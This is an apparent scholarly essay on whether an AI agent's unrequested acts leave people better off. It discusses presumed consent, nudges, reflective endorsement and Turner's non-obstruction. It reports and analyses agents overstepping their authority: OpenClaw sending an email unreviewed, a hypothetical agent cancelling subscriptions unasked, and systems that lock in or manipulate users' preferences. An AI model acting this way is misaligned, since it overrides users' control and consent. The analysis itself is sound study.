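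Someone presumes consent when they act without a person's agreement, on the assumption that the person would give it. Doctors do this when they operate on an unconscious patient. Like attributed gladness, presumed consent is only as reliable as the evidence for it. The two arguments for the view apply to it differently. If the presumption is right, the act still matches preferences that the act did not produce. But the person has not exercised any authority, so an agent that presumes consent when it could easily have asked can't claim to have respected that authority. The AI Village's thank-you emails relied on presumed consent, since the agents could not ask strangers for permission to write without writing to them.

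### Good results from acts that people had not approved

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, looked at what people say when an agent does competent work but doesn't check with them before acting. They recruited 20 undergraduate computer science students at Virginia Tech who had all used ChatGPT but never OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine and can read and write files, send messages and execute commands. Each student used OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, on a study computer with invented documents and a test email account. For each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how well the agent had done, how far they trusted it, and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. The table gives the average ratings.

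| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing a draft, and all 20 students raised this when asked what had been most confusing or risky about the task. Eighteen wanted a preview. Pochampally and colleagues call this pattern *delegation regret*. The person accepts that the agent did the job well but regrets that it acted without their authorisation. They distinguish it from disappointment at a bad result, and from a pilot's confusion when cockpit automation does something correct but unexpected.

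Their evidence is weaker than the name suggests. Two researchers inferred regret from written comments, not ratings, and they counted discomfort as well as regret. Asking what was risky also invites complaints. The email had the lowest success rating of the five, with a wide spread, so some students may have just disliked what the agent wrote. The task also told them to have the email drafted *and sent*. One student admitted asking OpenClaw to send it, but still thought it should have stopped for a person to review the text, since that person might have wanted to add or remove something.

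That comment shows how narrow consent can be. The student had agreed to an email to the professor but had not seen this one. When an act can't be undone, it is therefore most useful to ask just before it, when the person can read the draft and still reject it, because permission given at the start of the task covers much less.

The schedule is a clearer but milder example. Students rated the plan 4.30, but eight of the 20 were surprised that OpenClaw had also saved it as a file without telling them. The file did no harm, but one student complained that the agent had "failed to mention" it. The study did not wholly cause such objections, because 15 of the 20 students had listed security and unintended actions among their worries before they began.

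The stakes of a task did not explain the students' reactions. Submitting the wrong version of an assignment could hurt a student's grade, but students saw the least need for approval in the submission check. The agent only named the right file, and the students could check it themselves before acting. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people want to be asked when an act is irreversible and visible to others, but concede that the two tasks differ in too many ways to show which feature mattered. All the students also did the tasks in the same order and tested only one agent, in a version that sends emails without showing them first. None refused to use the tool again, and they agreed strongly that they would use it with the right safeguards (4.45 out of 5), so they objected to a particular way the agent acted.

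Apart from the risk of a mistake, unrequested help may bother people because it threatens their view of themselves. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 full-time workers in the United States to imagine preparing a client presentation. In the scenario, a colleague or ChatGPT helped, either at their request or unprompted. Participants rated how far the help threatened their view of themselves, for example by making them question their competence. They found unrequested help more threatening than requested help from both sources, with ratings of 2.83 versus 1.83 for the colleague and 2.70 versus 2.37 for ChatGPT. The difference was larger for the colleague, though requested help was more threatening when it came from ChatGPT.

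In a second experiment, with 571 workers, an assistant built into presentation software either waited for a request, offered to help, or sent a finished draft. The threat scores were 2.47, 2.93 and 2.84, so offering first did not make the help less threatening than going ahead. A polite question may not solve the problem, because the question is itself an intervention and can imply that the person needs help. But the effects were small, and participants only read a few lines about an imagined assistant, so they had no actual result to be glad of. Participants who received the unrequested draft found the assistant more threatening than those who had asked for help did, but expected nearly as much benefit from it (5.38 against 5.52). This comparison is the closest the experiment comes to separating the act from its result.

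The score $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ depends on the action as well as on the state it leads to, so a person can score the same schedule differently depending on whether the agent announced the file. Asking only "are you glad of the schedule?" would miss this difference, so someone checking an agent's claim would have to ask about both the result and how the agent brought it about.

### The dispute over unasked help

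Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* against forbidding agents to do anything unasked, which would be one way to avoid the resentment people may feel at acts they did not authorise. It points to people whose unasked help most of us admire, such as a delivery driver who notices uncollected post and knocks to check on an elderly resident. It wants AI systems to have "proactive prosocial drives", meaning dispositions to benefit people other than the user through useful action, not only by refusing to do harm. Its main argument is that as AI systems come to advise governments and run research organisations, small tendencies to point out a flood risk or a safety flaw could add up to very large benefits.

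Forethought accepts that this could let companies impose their own values, but answers that the drives should be uncontroversial and public. For instance, an agent should not widen or restrict access to abortion on its own initiative, because many people would see either as harmful. Forethought suggests working out what is uncontroversial by imagining asking all users how they would want AI models to behave in every situation, including when someone else is using them. Users might generally want models to steer users gently towards actions that leave everyone better off.

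This is presumed consent on a large scale, with the same weakness and another of its own. People can approve of a practice and still object when it is done to them. Thanking people for their work must be about as uncontroversial as an act can be, but Pike was furious to receive an automated thank-you. He wasn't a user of the agents either, so a poll of users would not have covered people in his position. A reader commenting on the essay says that no social drive is uncontroversial. That seems too strong for warning someone about a gas leak, but Forethought itself admits there is much more to say about where to draw the line.

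OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes a chain of command for reconciling instructions from different sources. In the passages that Forethought quotes, the assistant may pursue only goals that follow from applicable instructions. It must not adopt other goals as ends in themselves, or try to benefit humanity directly unless someone explicitly tells it to. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) likewise says that OpenAI does not want its models to pursue the company's goal of benefiting humanity on their own. If OpenAI trained them to decide which instructions to obey by their own view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for a very large number of people.

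OpenAI revised the Model Spec again on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list small edits and changes about relationships with teenagers, false premises and being clear about a model's limits. They mention no change to the rule on independent goals.

The two positions are closer than they seem. Forethought wants the drives it proposes to rank below rules against deception and below human control of the system, and it notes that OpenAI's document already allows some unasked action. Under that document, the assistant may push back on a user in the user's own interest and should try to prevent imminent harm. When an instruction is ambiguous, it should assume that the user has a weak preference for human flourishing, unless the context suggests otherwise. The two positions still differ on whether an agent should act for the good of third parties when neither they nor the user has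 asked it to.

Many of Forethought's examples don't go that far. A city planner raises concerns about flooding, or a financial adviser mentions the option of leaving money to charity, and somebody else still decides. The students in Virginia were comfortable with this kind of help and gave the internship comparison their highest trust rating. Taking action is riskier. OpenAI's guidance on side effects, which fits what the students said about the email, is that models should keep irreversible actions to a minimum, avoid bad surprises and prefer steps that someone can undo. An agent that follows this guidance can mention the flood risk to the planner without writing to the residents. Some people miss out on help as a result, like the elderly resident behind the door, who would have said yes but whom nobody thought to ask. OpenAI concedes that some people may disagree with what its chain of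 command produces in a particular case, but it thinks the balance is right because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

### Holding people to what they first wanted

The people in these studies still wanted much the same things an hour later. Over months or years, people's wants can change, and an agent that serves what they wanted at the start can end up working against what they are coming to want.

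Carroll and colleagues illustrate what they call reward lock-in with a hypothetical therapy chatbot. It learns what a user, Charlie, likes at the start, and is then trained to maximise the approval that this initial Charlie would give over long conversations. If the initial Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even though he would have come to question them on his own.

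Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences. By his scores, the system should expose him to conspiracy theories every time. If he later drifts back by chance to his natural state and wants to be left alone, the system still judges by his initial preferences, so the best policy is to convert him again. Initial reward protected Bob in the earlier version only because he happened to start in the state of mind that most readers favour.

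Carroll and colleagues point out that asking people again from time to time may not solve the problem. If the system has kept Bob supplied with conspiracy theories, he will say that he wants more of them. His new answer comes before the next exposure but after all the earlier ones, so it lacks the independence that was the reason for treating his earlier self as the judge. A defender of the view can reply that many people want room to change, so an agent that blocks change ignores something they wanted from the beginning. That may well be true of Charlie, but the reply doesn't apply to someone who starts out wanting never to change, as the young Russian did.

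Lock-in at least leaves the first self's preferences in place, but satisfying those preferences can destroy them. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he does become a poet, he will dislike it.

Carroll and colleagues have Derek the poet score each step of that life at −10. To see how the totals diverge, suppose that the first Derek scores each such step at +10, that a step of his ordinary life scores 0, and that the assistant's first encouragement is enough to turn him into a poet. Over $H$ steps of encouragement, the two ways of scoring give

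$$U_{\text{initial}} = 10H, \qquad U_{\text{as he goes}} = 10 - 10(H-1) = 20 - 10H.$$

By the first Derek's preferences, ten steps total +100. By the preferences he has at the start of each step, they total −80. Leaving him alone scores 0 either way. An assistant that serves the first Derek should therefore push him into poetry and keep him there, even though each further step that raises the first Derek's total is one the poet dislikes. The gap between the two totals has no limit, because the poet's dislike could be −1,000 per step without changing the first Derek's total. To fulfil the first Derek's ambition, the assistant also has to turn him into someone who no longer has it.

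This also shows that under initial reward, an agent scored by fixed preferences can still have a reason to do things that change someone's mind. It has no reason to change Derek's mind to get a better score from the new Derek, but it can have a reason to change his life in ways that also change his mind.

The example adapts one of Parfit's. He asks whether a man who once longed to be a poet, and no longer does, has any reason to write poems now. Parfit notes that the man's desire was not *conditional on its own persistence*: he wanted to be a poet whether or not he would still want it later. Most everyday desires are conditional on persisting. Someone who asks at noon for a curry that evening does not want it forced on her if by seven she can't face it. $R_{\theta_0}$ as written treats every desire as unconditional, because it scores only what happens in the world, regardless of the person's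 state of mind at the time. An agent could avoid many bad outcomes by asking at the start what the person would want if they changed their mind. Derek might answer that he wants to go on regardless. People do accept unhappiness for the sake of an ambition, and an outsider who overrules them is no longer judging by their own lights. But if the assistant lets Derek stop once he is an unhappy poet, the later Derek has become the judge. If it doesn't, it forces him to go on with a life he hates because of the wishes of an earlier self who no longer exists.

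### Outcomes that nobody can judge in advance

Derek's ambition was at least definite enough to judge the outcome against. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that for some choices the earlier self cannot provide such a standard. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if people can learn what it is like only by having it, as with the first taste of an unfamiliar fruit. It is *personally transformative* if it changes what they care about most. Having a first child is Paul's main real-life example of both.

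The argument starts from the standard account of rational choice, in which a person gives each possible outcome a value, weights it by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. For some of the largest decisions in life, much of the value depends on what it will be like to live with the result. Before having a first child, a person can't know what that will be like for her, however many books she reads. She therefore has no value to put into the calculation, and $R_{\theta_0}$ lacks a number the agent needs. If the experience will also change what she cares about, even a correct guess about how it will feel doesn't settle whether to judge it by her tastes before or after. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein later applied the point to nudges, small changes in how officials or firms present a choice. Nudges are usually defended on the grounds that they make people better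 off as judged by themselves, but this test may have no single answer when the nudge changes the person who is judging.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replied in "Transformative Experience and Decision Theory" (2015) that people can be uncertain about their own future values just as they can about anything else. Suppose a woman considering a move abroad learns from the experiences of people like her that she has a 70% chance of a life worth +10 to her and a 30% chance of one worth −5. The expected value of moving is $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 5 = 5.5$, which she can compare with the expected value of staying. Paul objects that someone who chooses this way has let statistics about other people replace her own view of her life.

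Another difficulty with applying Pettigrew's method to an agent's claim is that the reports come from people who have already moved. If they have become attached to their new lives, most would be glad whichever way they had chosen. A person who relies on these reports beforehand is in effect letting later selves decide. If the agent also collects the reports and decides who counts as "people like her", her prior consent again depends on what the agent tells her.

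Another reply is that how an outcome will feel is often only part of what matters. A woman may refuse to move abroad because her father is ill and needs her, and she knows this without knowing how life there would feel. Paul's argument then applies only to decisions in which the unknown experience would determine the choice.

Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), describes people who acquire new values gradually. Someone takes a class in classical music before she loves it, because she dimly senses that it is worth loving and hopes to see why. This suggests that an agent could arrange for a person to spend a month in the new city before signing a lease, then ask her again whether she wants to move. Such trials work well for decisions about where to live, but badly for decisions about having children. They also weaken consent as evidence, because every "yes" after the first comes from someone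 whom the earlier steps have changed. An agent could lead a person, through steps she agreed to one at a time, to an outcome she would have refused at the start.

Paul's own answer is that a person can choose a transformative experience to find out what it is like and who she will become. She can judge in advance whether she wants to find out. Her consent then makes the decision hers, but it predicts almost nothing about whether she will be glad. An agent that helped her move abroad for that reason could truthfully say that she had agreed to go, but it could not use her agreement as evidence that she was better off there.

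## The view that a better-informed self is the judge

Before an act, a person may not know what she is agreeing to. Afterwards she knows, but the agent may have turned her into someone who approves. A third view avoids both problems by appealing to the person she would be if she had the relevant facts and time to think. The approval she would then give is *endorsement on reflection*. With $\theta^*$ for that state of mind, the claim that the agent left her better off becomes

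$$EU_{\theta^*}(\pi) > EU_{\theta^*}(\pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands him box A has followed his instruction without helping him. Fred would have asked for box B had he known, and once he opens box A, he will wish he had. Acting on the choice he would make if he knew doesn't impose anyone else's values on him, because he wants the diamond either way.

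People can also choose badly when they have all the facts. Alice, who told her assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food, may know everything about burgers and still order one that she would turn down on a calmer day. Most versions of the view therefore make the judge calm and unhurried as well as informed. The view is attractive because it keeps people's own values as the standard while allowing that they can be mistaken about what is good for them. If the agent can tell Fred where the diamond is, nobody needs to imagine an informed Fred. The view matters when there is no time to explain or the explanation would take years.

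### The ideal advisor

Peter Railton gave the best-known version of this view in "Moral Realism" (1986). In his example, Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels miserable, and longs for milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, will make him feel worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete knowledge of Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances and reasons without error. On Railton's view, what is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want if Lonnie-Plus were about to find himself in Lonnie's place. Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink clear fluids.

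The condition about taking Lonnie's place matters because Lonnie-Plus already knows what a doctor would tell him and doesn't need the advice himself. If his wishes for himself were the standard, seeing a doctor would not count as good for Lonnie. As an advisor, however, he wants the ignorant Lonnie to see one. An agent that follows this view should likewise plan for people as they are, including their forgetfulness, and not for the well-informed people it imagines.

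In "Facts and Values" (1986), Railton adds that something can be good for a person only if he would find it in some way compelling, at least when rational and aware. Without that condition, the better-informed advisor would be no different from an outsider who claims to know what is good for him.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Fred's missing fact is easy to supply, but Yudkowsky wanted a standard for a much harder case, deciding what a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human) should do for humanity. He proposes that the AI work out what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, and then act where those wishes cohere. The strength and clarity of a wish matter as well as the number of people who hold it, so a weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear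 one held by 10%.

Extrapolating toward the people we wished we were can change our motives as well as what we know. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve, saying that Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, though he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky holds that killing Steve would not help Fred, even leaving aside the harm to Steve. The extrapolation removes a motive that Fred himself rejects, rather than supplying a fact about Steve that he was missing.

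Yudkowsky gives names to the ways an extrapolation can become unreliable. *Spread* means that the person's future wishes are unpredictable. *Muddle* means that they conflict, as when someone would not want a banana if she got one and would complain if she didn't. With $A$ for getting the banana and $B$ for going without,

$$EU_{\theta_A}(B) > EU_{\theta_A}(A) \quad \text{and} \quad EU_{\theta_B}(A) > EU_{\theta_B}(B).$$

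The woman whose agent applied for a job in another city would have been glad either way, but this person will be sorry either way.

*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At a medium distance, she would need extensive education and argument before she agreed. At a long distance, she would find the wish incomprehensible.

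Yudkowsky thinks that when people guess what a better-informed version of someone else would want, they should stay close to what that person says they want now, because people are bad at extrapolating each other and too fond of meddling. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his decision. Yudkowsky makes an exception for very powerful helpers. In his view, a genie that explains why a wish is deadly, and then grants it because Fred insists, has done something close to murder.

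He also treats warnings differently from instructions. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp. That is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes, though it may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now. He offers such rules tentatively, and before finishing the essay he decides that they describe a pleasant world to live in and might not belong in the AI's starting design.

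### Reliance on an AI system

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a more modest form of the idea. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic intends the models to have, and the company uses it in training. The January 2026 version tells Claude not to encourage people to depend on it when that isn't in their interest, and gives a test: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection".

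A programmer may want Claude to write some code without wanting to learn how to write it herself. But if she has said she wants to improve her programming, handing her finished code may be the wrong kind of help. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

These extrapolations go only slightly beyond what people have said or would readily confirm. Askell and colleagues don't specify how much reflection the test requires or what information it should draw on. They do limit the test by asking Claude to respect people's right to decide matters within their own lives, and to care about their long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. They also want people to come away from a conversation *feeling* better off, which makes the later self a judge too. The two judges can disagree, as when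 a student who has relied on Claude for every essay feels better off after each one but, on reflection, wishes she had written some herself.

### "As judged by themselves"

Economists and lawyers have argued over a similar test for nudges. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), Sunstein acknowledges that this test doesn't specify whether the judge is the person before the nudge, after it, or with full information and no biases. He responds by separating different kinds of cases.

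In many cases of nudging, people have clear preferences beforehand and the nudge helps them get what they want. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine, but he forgets. His doctor sends him text reminders, and he is very glad to get them. It makes no difference here whether the judge is Luke as he is now or a better-informed Luke.

Other nudges help people resist temptation. Ted smokes, wishes he had never started and can't stop. When the government requires graphic pictures of disease on cigarette packets, he can't bear to look at them, so he quits and is glad. Such nudges pass Sunstein's test if people like Ted welcome them beforehand as well as afterwards. Sunstein thinks many people have problems with self-control. He surveyed about 200 people online, and 70% agreed that they had such a problem, large or small.

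*Better off, as judged by themselves*, the economist Robert Sugden's (2017) reply to Sunstein, objects that this question sets the bar very low. The question also opens by telling respondents that many people believe they have such an issue, which is itself a nudge. Sugden would rather look at how many people use tools to restrain themselves. One British betting firm with 2.7 million online users offered a "panic button" that locked gamblers out of their accounts for a fixed period, and it was used about 3,000 times a week. That is roughly 0.1% of users in a week, or nearly 6% in a year if nobody locked an account twice. Neither figure includes gamblers who wanted to stop but never pressed the button, so the numbers don't clearly favour either side.

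The hardest cases are those in which the nudge creates the preference. Mary prefers whichever health plan is her default, whether it is the cheap Bronze plan or the more expensive Gold plan with wider cover. Thomas is unsure about an operation. He goes ahead if his doctor stresses what he could lose without it, and declines if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it. Sunstein accepts that Thomas will think he is better off either way. The test still excludes nudges that people dislike even afterwards. To choose among the rest, Sunstein suggests investigating people's welfare directly, or finding out what informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves.

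Sunstein also holds that the real aim is welfare, and that people's own judgments are a good but imperfect test of it. Sugden points out that, on one reading, this would let an expert overrule the chooser whenever the expert was the better judge of the chooser's welfare. People would then be better off by their own lights only by coincidence.

### The dispute over the inner rational agent

Sugden also doubts that Thomas's contentment would last. Just before the operation, Thomas might read a medical website that stresses the risks, and wish he had refused. If his judgment depends on how the options are framed, it can't settle which framing should have guided his choice. According to Sugden, Thaler and Sunstein therefore need *latent preferences*, the ones Thomas would reveal if he were fully informed and made no psychological errors. These would be his preferences in the state $\theta^*$.

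Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this way of recovering preferences assumes the human mind contains a rational agent with settled preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices. They find this implausible as psychology and as philosophy. If no such agent exists, removing someone's errors may not reveal a single set of preferences.

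One of Sunstein's own cases shows how this could happen. Gretchen eats high-calorie meals in her employer's cafeteria and likes them a lot. When the employer moves the salads and fruit to the front, she eats those instead and likes them a lot too. Sunstein stipulates that she has no bias, so there is no error to correct, and her preference depends on the layout of the counter.

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* describes a conflict between the principle that a person's own choices determine what is good for her and the principle that what is good for her doesn't change with the context in which she chooses. The two principles can't both hold for Mary, because she chooses Bronze under one default and Gold under the other. A planner has to give up one of the principles or find a reason to discount one of her choices.

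Defenders of corrected preferences don't have to assume that each person has a rational agent inside them. *The econ within or the econ above* (2023) examines whether correction requires that assumption. A defender could instead treat correction as making a person's attitudes fit together. Ted's smoking conflicts with his own wish to stop, so an observer can call it a mistake without supposing that there is a rational Ted inside him. Sunstein adds that in many ordinary cases a nudge changes the choices of people who lack information or are biased, but not the choices of informed people. This is fair evidence that the nudge corrects something.

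These replies work for Luke and Ted but not for Mary or Gretchen, whose attitudes may fit together under either arrangement. An agent that manages someone's insurance, groceries or calendar sets defaults all the time, so it will meet many such cases. In these cases, it may be true both that the person would endorse the result on reflection and that she would have endorsed the alternative.

### Whether one self can judge every life

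Even if a person's preferences were settled, the ideal advisor might not be able to judge which life would be best for them. In "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), the philosopher David Sobel argues that knowing what a life is like often requires living it, and that living some lives makes it impossible to know others from the inside. One of his examples is an Amish woman who doesn't know what the wider society has to offer. An advisor who has tried every other life can't experience hers as she does, because not having had those experiences is part of what her life is like.

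Sobel considers having the advisor live each life in turn, with his memory of the others wiped, and then restoring all the memories. But someone who suddenly remembers hundreds of incompatible lives may be unable to judge them calmly. The advisor might also be so far above the person he advises that he regards her life the way many people would regard life after a severe brain injury, and thinks her better off dead.

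Connie Rosati, in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995), adds that people's character affects how they take in information. A timid person and a bold one can learn the same facts about mountaineering and appreciate different things in them. If the better-informed self is given every trait needed to appreciate every life, it becomes a different person, and it is then unclear why its verdict should bind the original one.

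A defender can answer much of this objection by asking less of the advisor. To check an agent's claim, the advisor only needs to compare what the agent did with the baseline. He doesn't need to live an Amish life to compare two televisions or two hotels. The objection still applies to moving abroad or having a child, where, as Paul argues, people can't know beforehand what the result will be like.

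Rosati offered an answer to the question of authority in "Internalism and the Good for a Person" (1996). She proposed that the advisor should be idealized in ways that would make the actual person care about its verdicts, when she thinks about it in ordinary good conditions such as being awake, calm and free of obvious error. Most people care what they would want if they knew which box held the diamond, but fewer would care what they would want after a thousand lifetimes. This is a reason to keep the advisor similar to the actual person, and it allows two people to have different advisors.

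The philosopher David Enoch asks in "Why Idealize?" (2005) why a person's judgment should count for more under ideal conditions. We trust a witness who had good light because the light helped her see what happened. If nothing is good for a person apart from her own attitudes, it is unclear what better conditions would help her see. Sobel, who defends views of this general kind despite his objections to full information, replied in "Subjectivism and Idealization" (2009) that people want things as they really are, and information lets them respond to the real thing. Someone who wants a diamond, for example, wants a real one. This reply justifies giving the judge facts, but it gives less support to making the judge calmer, kinder or more consistent.

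### Different idealisations, different verdicts

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) argues that there are many ways to improve a person and that no fact about the world determines which one is right. In one of his cases, he meets a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with patterns of light that bounce between tiny machines. He can't explain why in terms ordinary Joe would understand, and he admits that the result probably isn't conscious. Ordinary Joe would rather create happy puppies, which galaxy Joe calls a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may see something precious that ordinary Joe can't, or his values may have become alien to ordinary Joe.

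In a less far-fetched case, a novel contains no falsehoods or bad logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. Whether his better-informed self is an egoist or an altruist depends on whether being fully informed includes having read the novel. After reading it, he would say it had opened his eyes, just as Bob would approve of the conspiracy theories after being influenced.

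The person could choose the procedure for idealising himself, but he may be as torn about procedures as about everything else, or may choose one that keeps him ignorant. Leaving the choice to his idealised self is circular. Carlsmith compares it to telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to use the best system to vote on which one to adopt. The idealised self's approval of the procedure that produced him doesn't help much, because brainwashing can produce people who approve of being brainwashed.

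Reflection can also make judgment worse. In a 1993 experiment by the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues, students chose a poster to take home. Those who first had to analyse their reasons for liking or disliking each poster tended to choose different ones from the other students, and they were less satisfied with their choice when researchers phoned about three weeks later. Choosing a poster is a minor decision, and writing down reasons is only one kind of reflection. Still, an agent that simulates a user thinking at length can't assume that the simulated user judges better.

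Carlsmith considers two replies on behalf of the view. Different ways of idealising a person might lead to much the same values, or they might lead to different values that still agree often enough to be useful. None of his plausible idealised selves wants to devote his life to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him even if those selves disagree about much else. He himself suggests treating idealised selves as advisors and accepting that the actual person still chooses which to follow.

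The second reply seems more promising for an agent's claim. Any reasonable way of informing Fred makes him ask for box B, but whether Mary would endorse Gold may depend on whether she spends the afternoon with an actuary or with a friend who has just received a large hospital bill. An agent that simulates only one of those afternoons therefore helps decide whether she endorses it.

### What could count against the claim

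The idealised self is hypothetical, so on this view people can only infer whether it would be glad. Even Mary is making a prediction when she says that she would approve if she thought about it more. An agent can therefore easily explain complaints away, as a doctor can by treating them as symptoms. If a person learns more and still complains, the agent can answer that she still doesn't know enough.

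The remedy is to make the agent commit itself in advance. It should state which facts the person lacks and what she will conclude once she has them, and then someone should actually give her the facts. Imagine an agent that cancels gym memberships without asking, and 200 users who object. The agent predicts that 80% will approve once they see that they haven't been to the gym for a year. A third party shows these records to 100 of them, chosen at random, asks all 200 for their verdict a week later, and finds one of two results:

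| Result | Approve after seeing the records | Approve without seeing them |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction roughly holds | 78 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| The prediction fails | 35 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

In the second case the users had not overlooked the facts. Perhaps they were paying for the possibility of going back, and the agent had misread what they wanted. The users who don't see the records are needed as a comparison, because some people calm down in a week anyway. The agent also shouldn't write the explanation or choose the users, since it could then steer the answer as the shopping chatbots did.

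Medicine has something close to this test. Decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that explain treatment options and their likely results. Dawn Stacey and colleagues (2017) reviewed 105 trials that compared patients who used these aids with patients who had usual care or other information. Patients who used the aids scored about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale of knowledge. They were also about 14% less likely, in relative terms, to choose major elective surgery, though the data were also consistent with no effect. These results don't support the idea that hesitant patients would all agree to an operation if they understood it. They also show that large gains in knowledge can go with modest changes in what people choose.

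One can also look at people who already have the information, as Sunstein suggests. In "Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?" (2015), the economist Bart Bronnenberg and colleagues found that when a shop's own brand of headache remedy with the same active ingredient was available, the average American shopper still bought the national brand 26% of the time, compared with 9% for pharmacists. This gives some support to an agent that buys the cheaper version for its user, but pharmacists may differ from other shoppers in more than knowledge.

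Deliberation studies give people time and discussion as well as facts. In the deliberative polls developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, talks in moderated groups, questions experts and answers the same survey before and after. In *America in One Room*, about 500 voters did this over four days in 2019, and Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals. These were opinions about policy, and the organisers chose the briefings and the experts. Repeating the exercise with different briefings would show whether the results agree, which bears on Carlsmith's worry about rival idealisations. An agent's developer could do something similar on a small scale by having two groups of users learn about a decision from different sources.

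People are mediocre at predicting what others want, even when they only have to predict what someone would say now rather than after long reflection. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies in which surrogates, usually close family, predicted what treatment a patient would want in a hypothetical illness. Their predictions matched the patient's own answers 68% of the time.

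All these tests can only consult a slightly better-informed self. Nobody can educate a user for twenty years to find out whether the agent was right about her, and galaxy Joe is hypothetical, so nobody can ask him. Yudkowsky raises the possibility of a *last judge*, a person who would look at the extrapolated outcome before the AI acted and return only a yes or a no. He admits this is hard to set up safely, since a good future might horrify people today much as the present would horrify someone from 1800. The judge would also have limited information, so a refusal could mean that the outcome is bad or that the judge hasn't understood it.

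Until someone can test a prediction about what a better-informed user would want, the uncertainty gives an agent more reason to hold back than to go ahead. If the agent expects that a user would object to a purchase once she knew the return policy, it can wait and tell her about the policy. If she is refusing a purchase that it expects she would later approve of, it can explain why and ask again. If she still refuses, buying it anyway would leave her with something she had refused, based on a prediction she had just had the chance to confirm and didn't.

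## Views that avoid choosing a judge

The person beforehand, the person afterwards and a better-informed version of them can disagree about an act. Some proposals therefore let none of them decide alone. They permit only acts that would be acceptable from every relevant standpoint, or they limit how much an agent may change a person, so that judgments from those standpoints stay similar.

### Keeping every goal within reach

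In 2020 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed judging an agent by what people can still achieve once it is running. He calls an agent *non-obstructive* if, for every goal in some set, the person can achieve at least as much with the agent on as with it off. He wanted to explain why people value *corrigible* AI systems, meaning ones that let people correct them and don't manipulate those people. He argues that nobody can write down exactly what people want, so it is safer to build systems that leave many possible goals within reach.

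In symbols, an agent with policy $\pi$ is non-obstructive if

$$V_P^{\text{pol}(P)}(\text{on} \mid \pi) \;\ge\; V_P^{\text{pol}(P)}(\text{off} \mid \pi) \quad \text{for every } P \in S.$$

$S$ is the set of protected goals. Each goal $P$ is a *payoff function*, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. The function $\text{pol}$ takes a goal and returns the plan the person would follow if she had that goal. $V$ is her expected payoff, scored by $P$, from following that plan when she starts with the agent on or off.

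Suppose a woman is deciding whether to let an agent manage her savings. She might want to buy a flat, travel or start a business. The invented scores below, out of 100, show how well she could do at each goal if she had that goal and pursued it.

| Goal | Agent off | Agent locks the money in a housing fund for five years | Agent moves the money to a better account that she can empty at any time |
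|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a flat | 40 | 80 | 45 |
| Travel | 50 | 10 | 52 |
| Start a business | 30 | 5 | 33 |

The agent that uses the housing fund does very well if she wants a flat, but it obstructs the other two goals. The agent that uses the better account passes on all three without knowing which one she has. It follows the same policy whatever she wants, and she acts according to her own goal, so the agent can serve many goals by leaving the decision to her. She may want to travel now, want a flat in five years, and on reflection prefer a business. If all three goals are in $S$, nobody has to choose whether to judge the agent by her present, future or reflective preferences.

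Some manipulation also violates the condition. Turner imagines asking an AI to help him buy shoes. If he would end up with blue shoes no matter what he wanted at first, the AI is probably manipulating him, and it obstructs most of the preferences he might have had.

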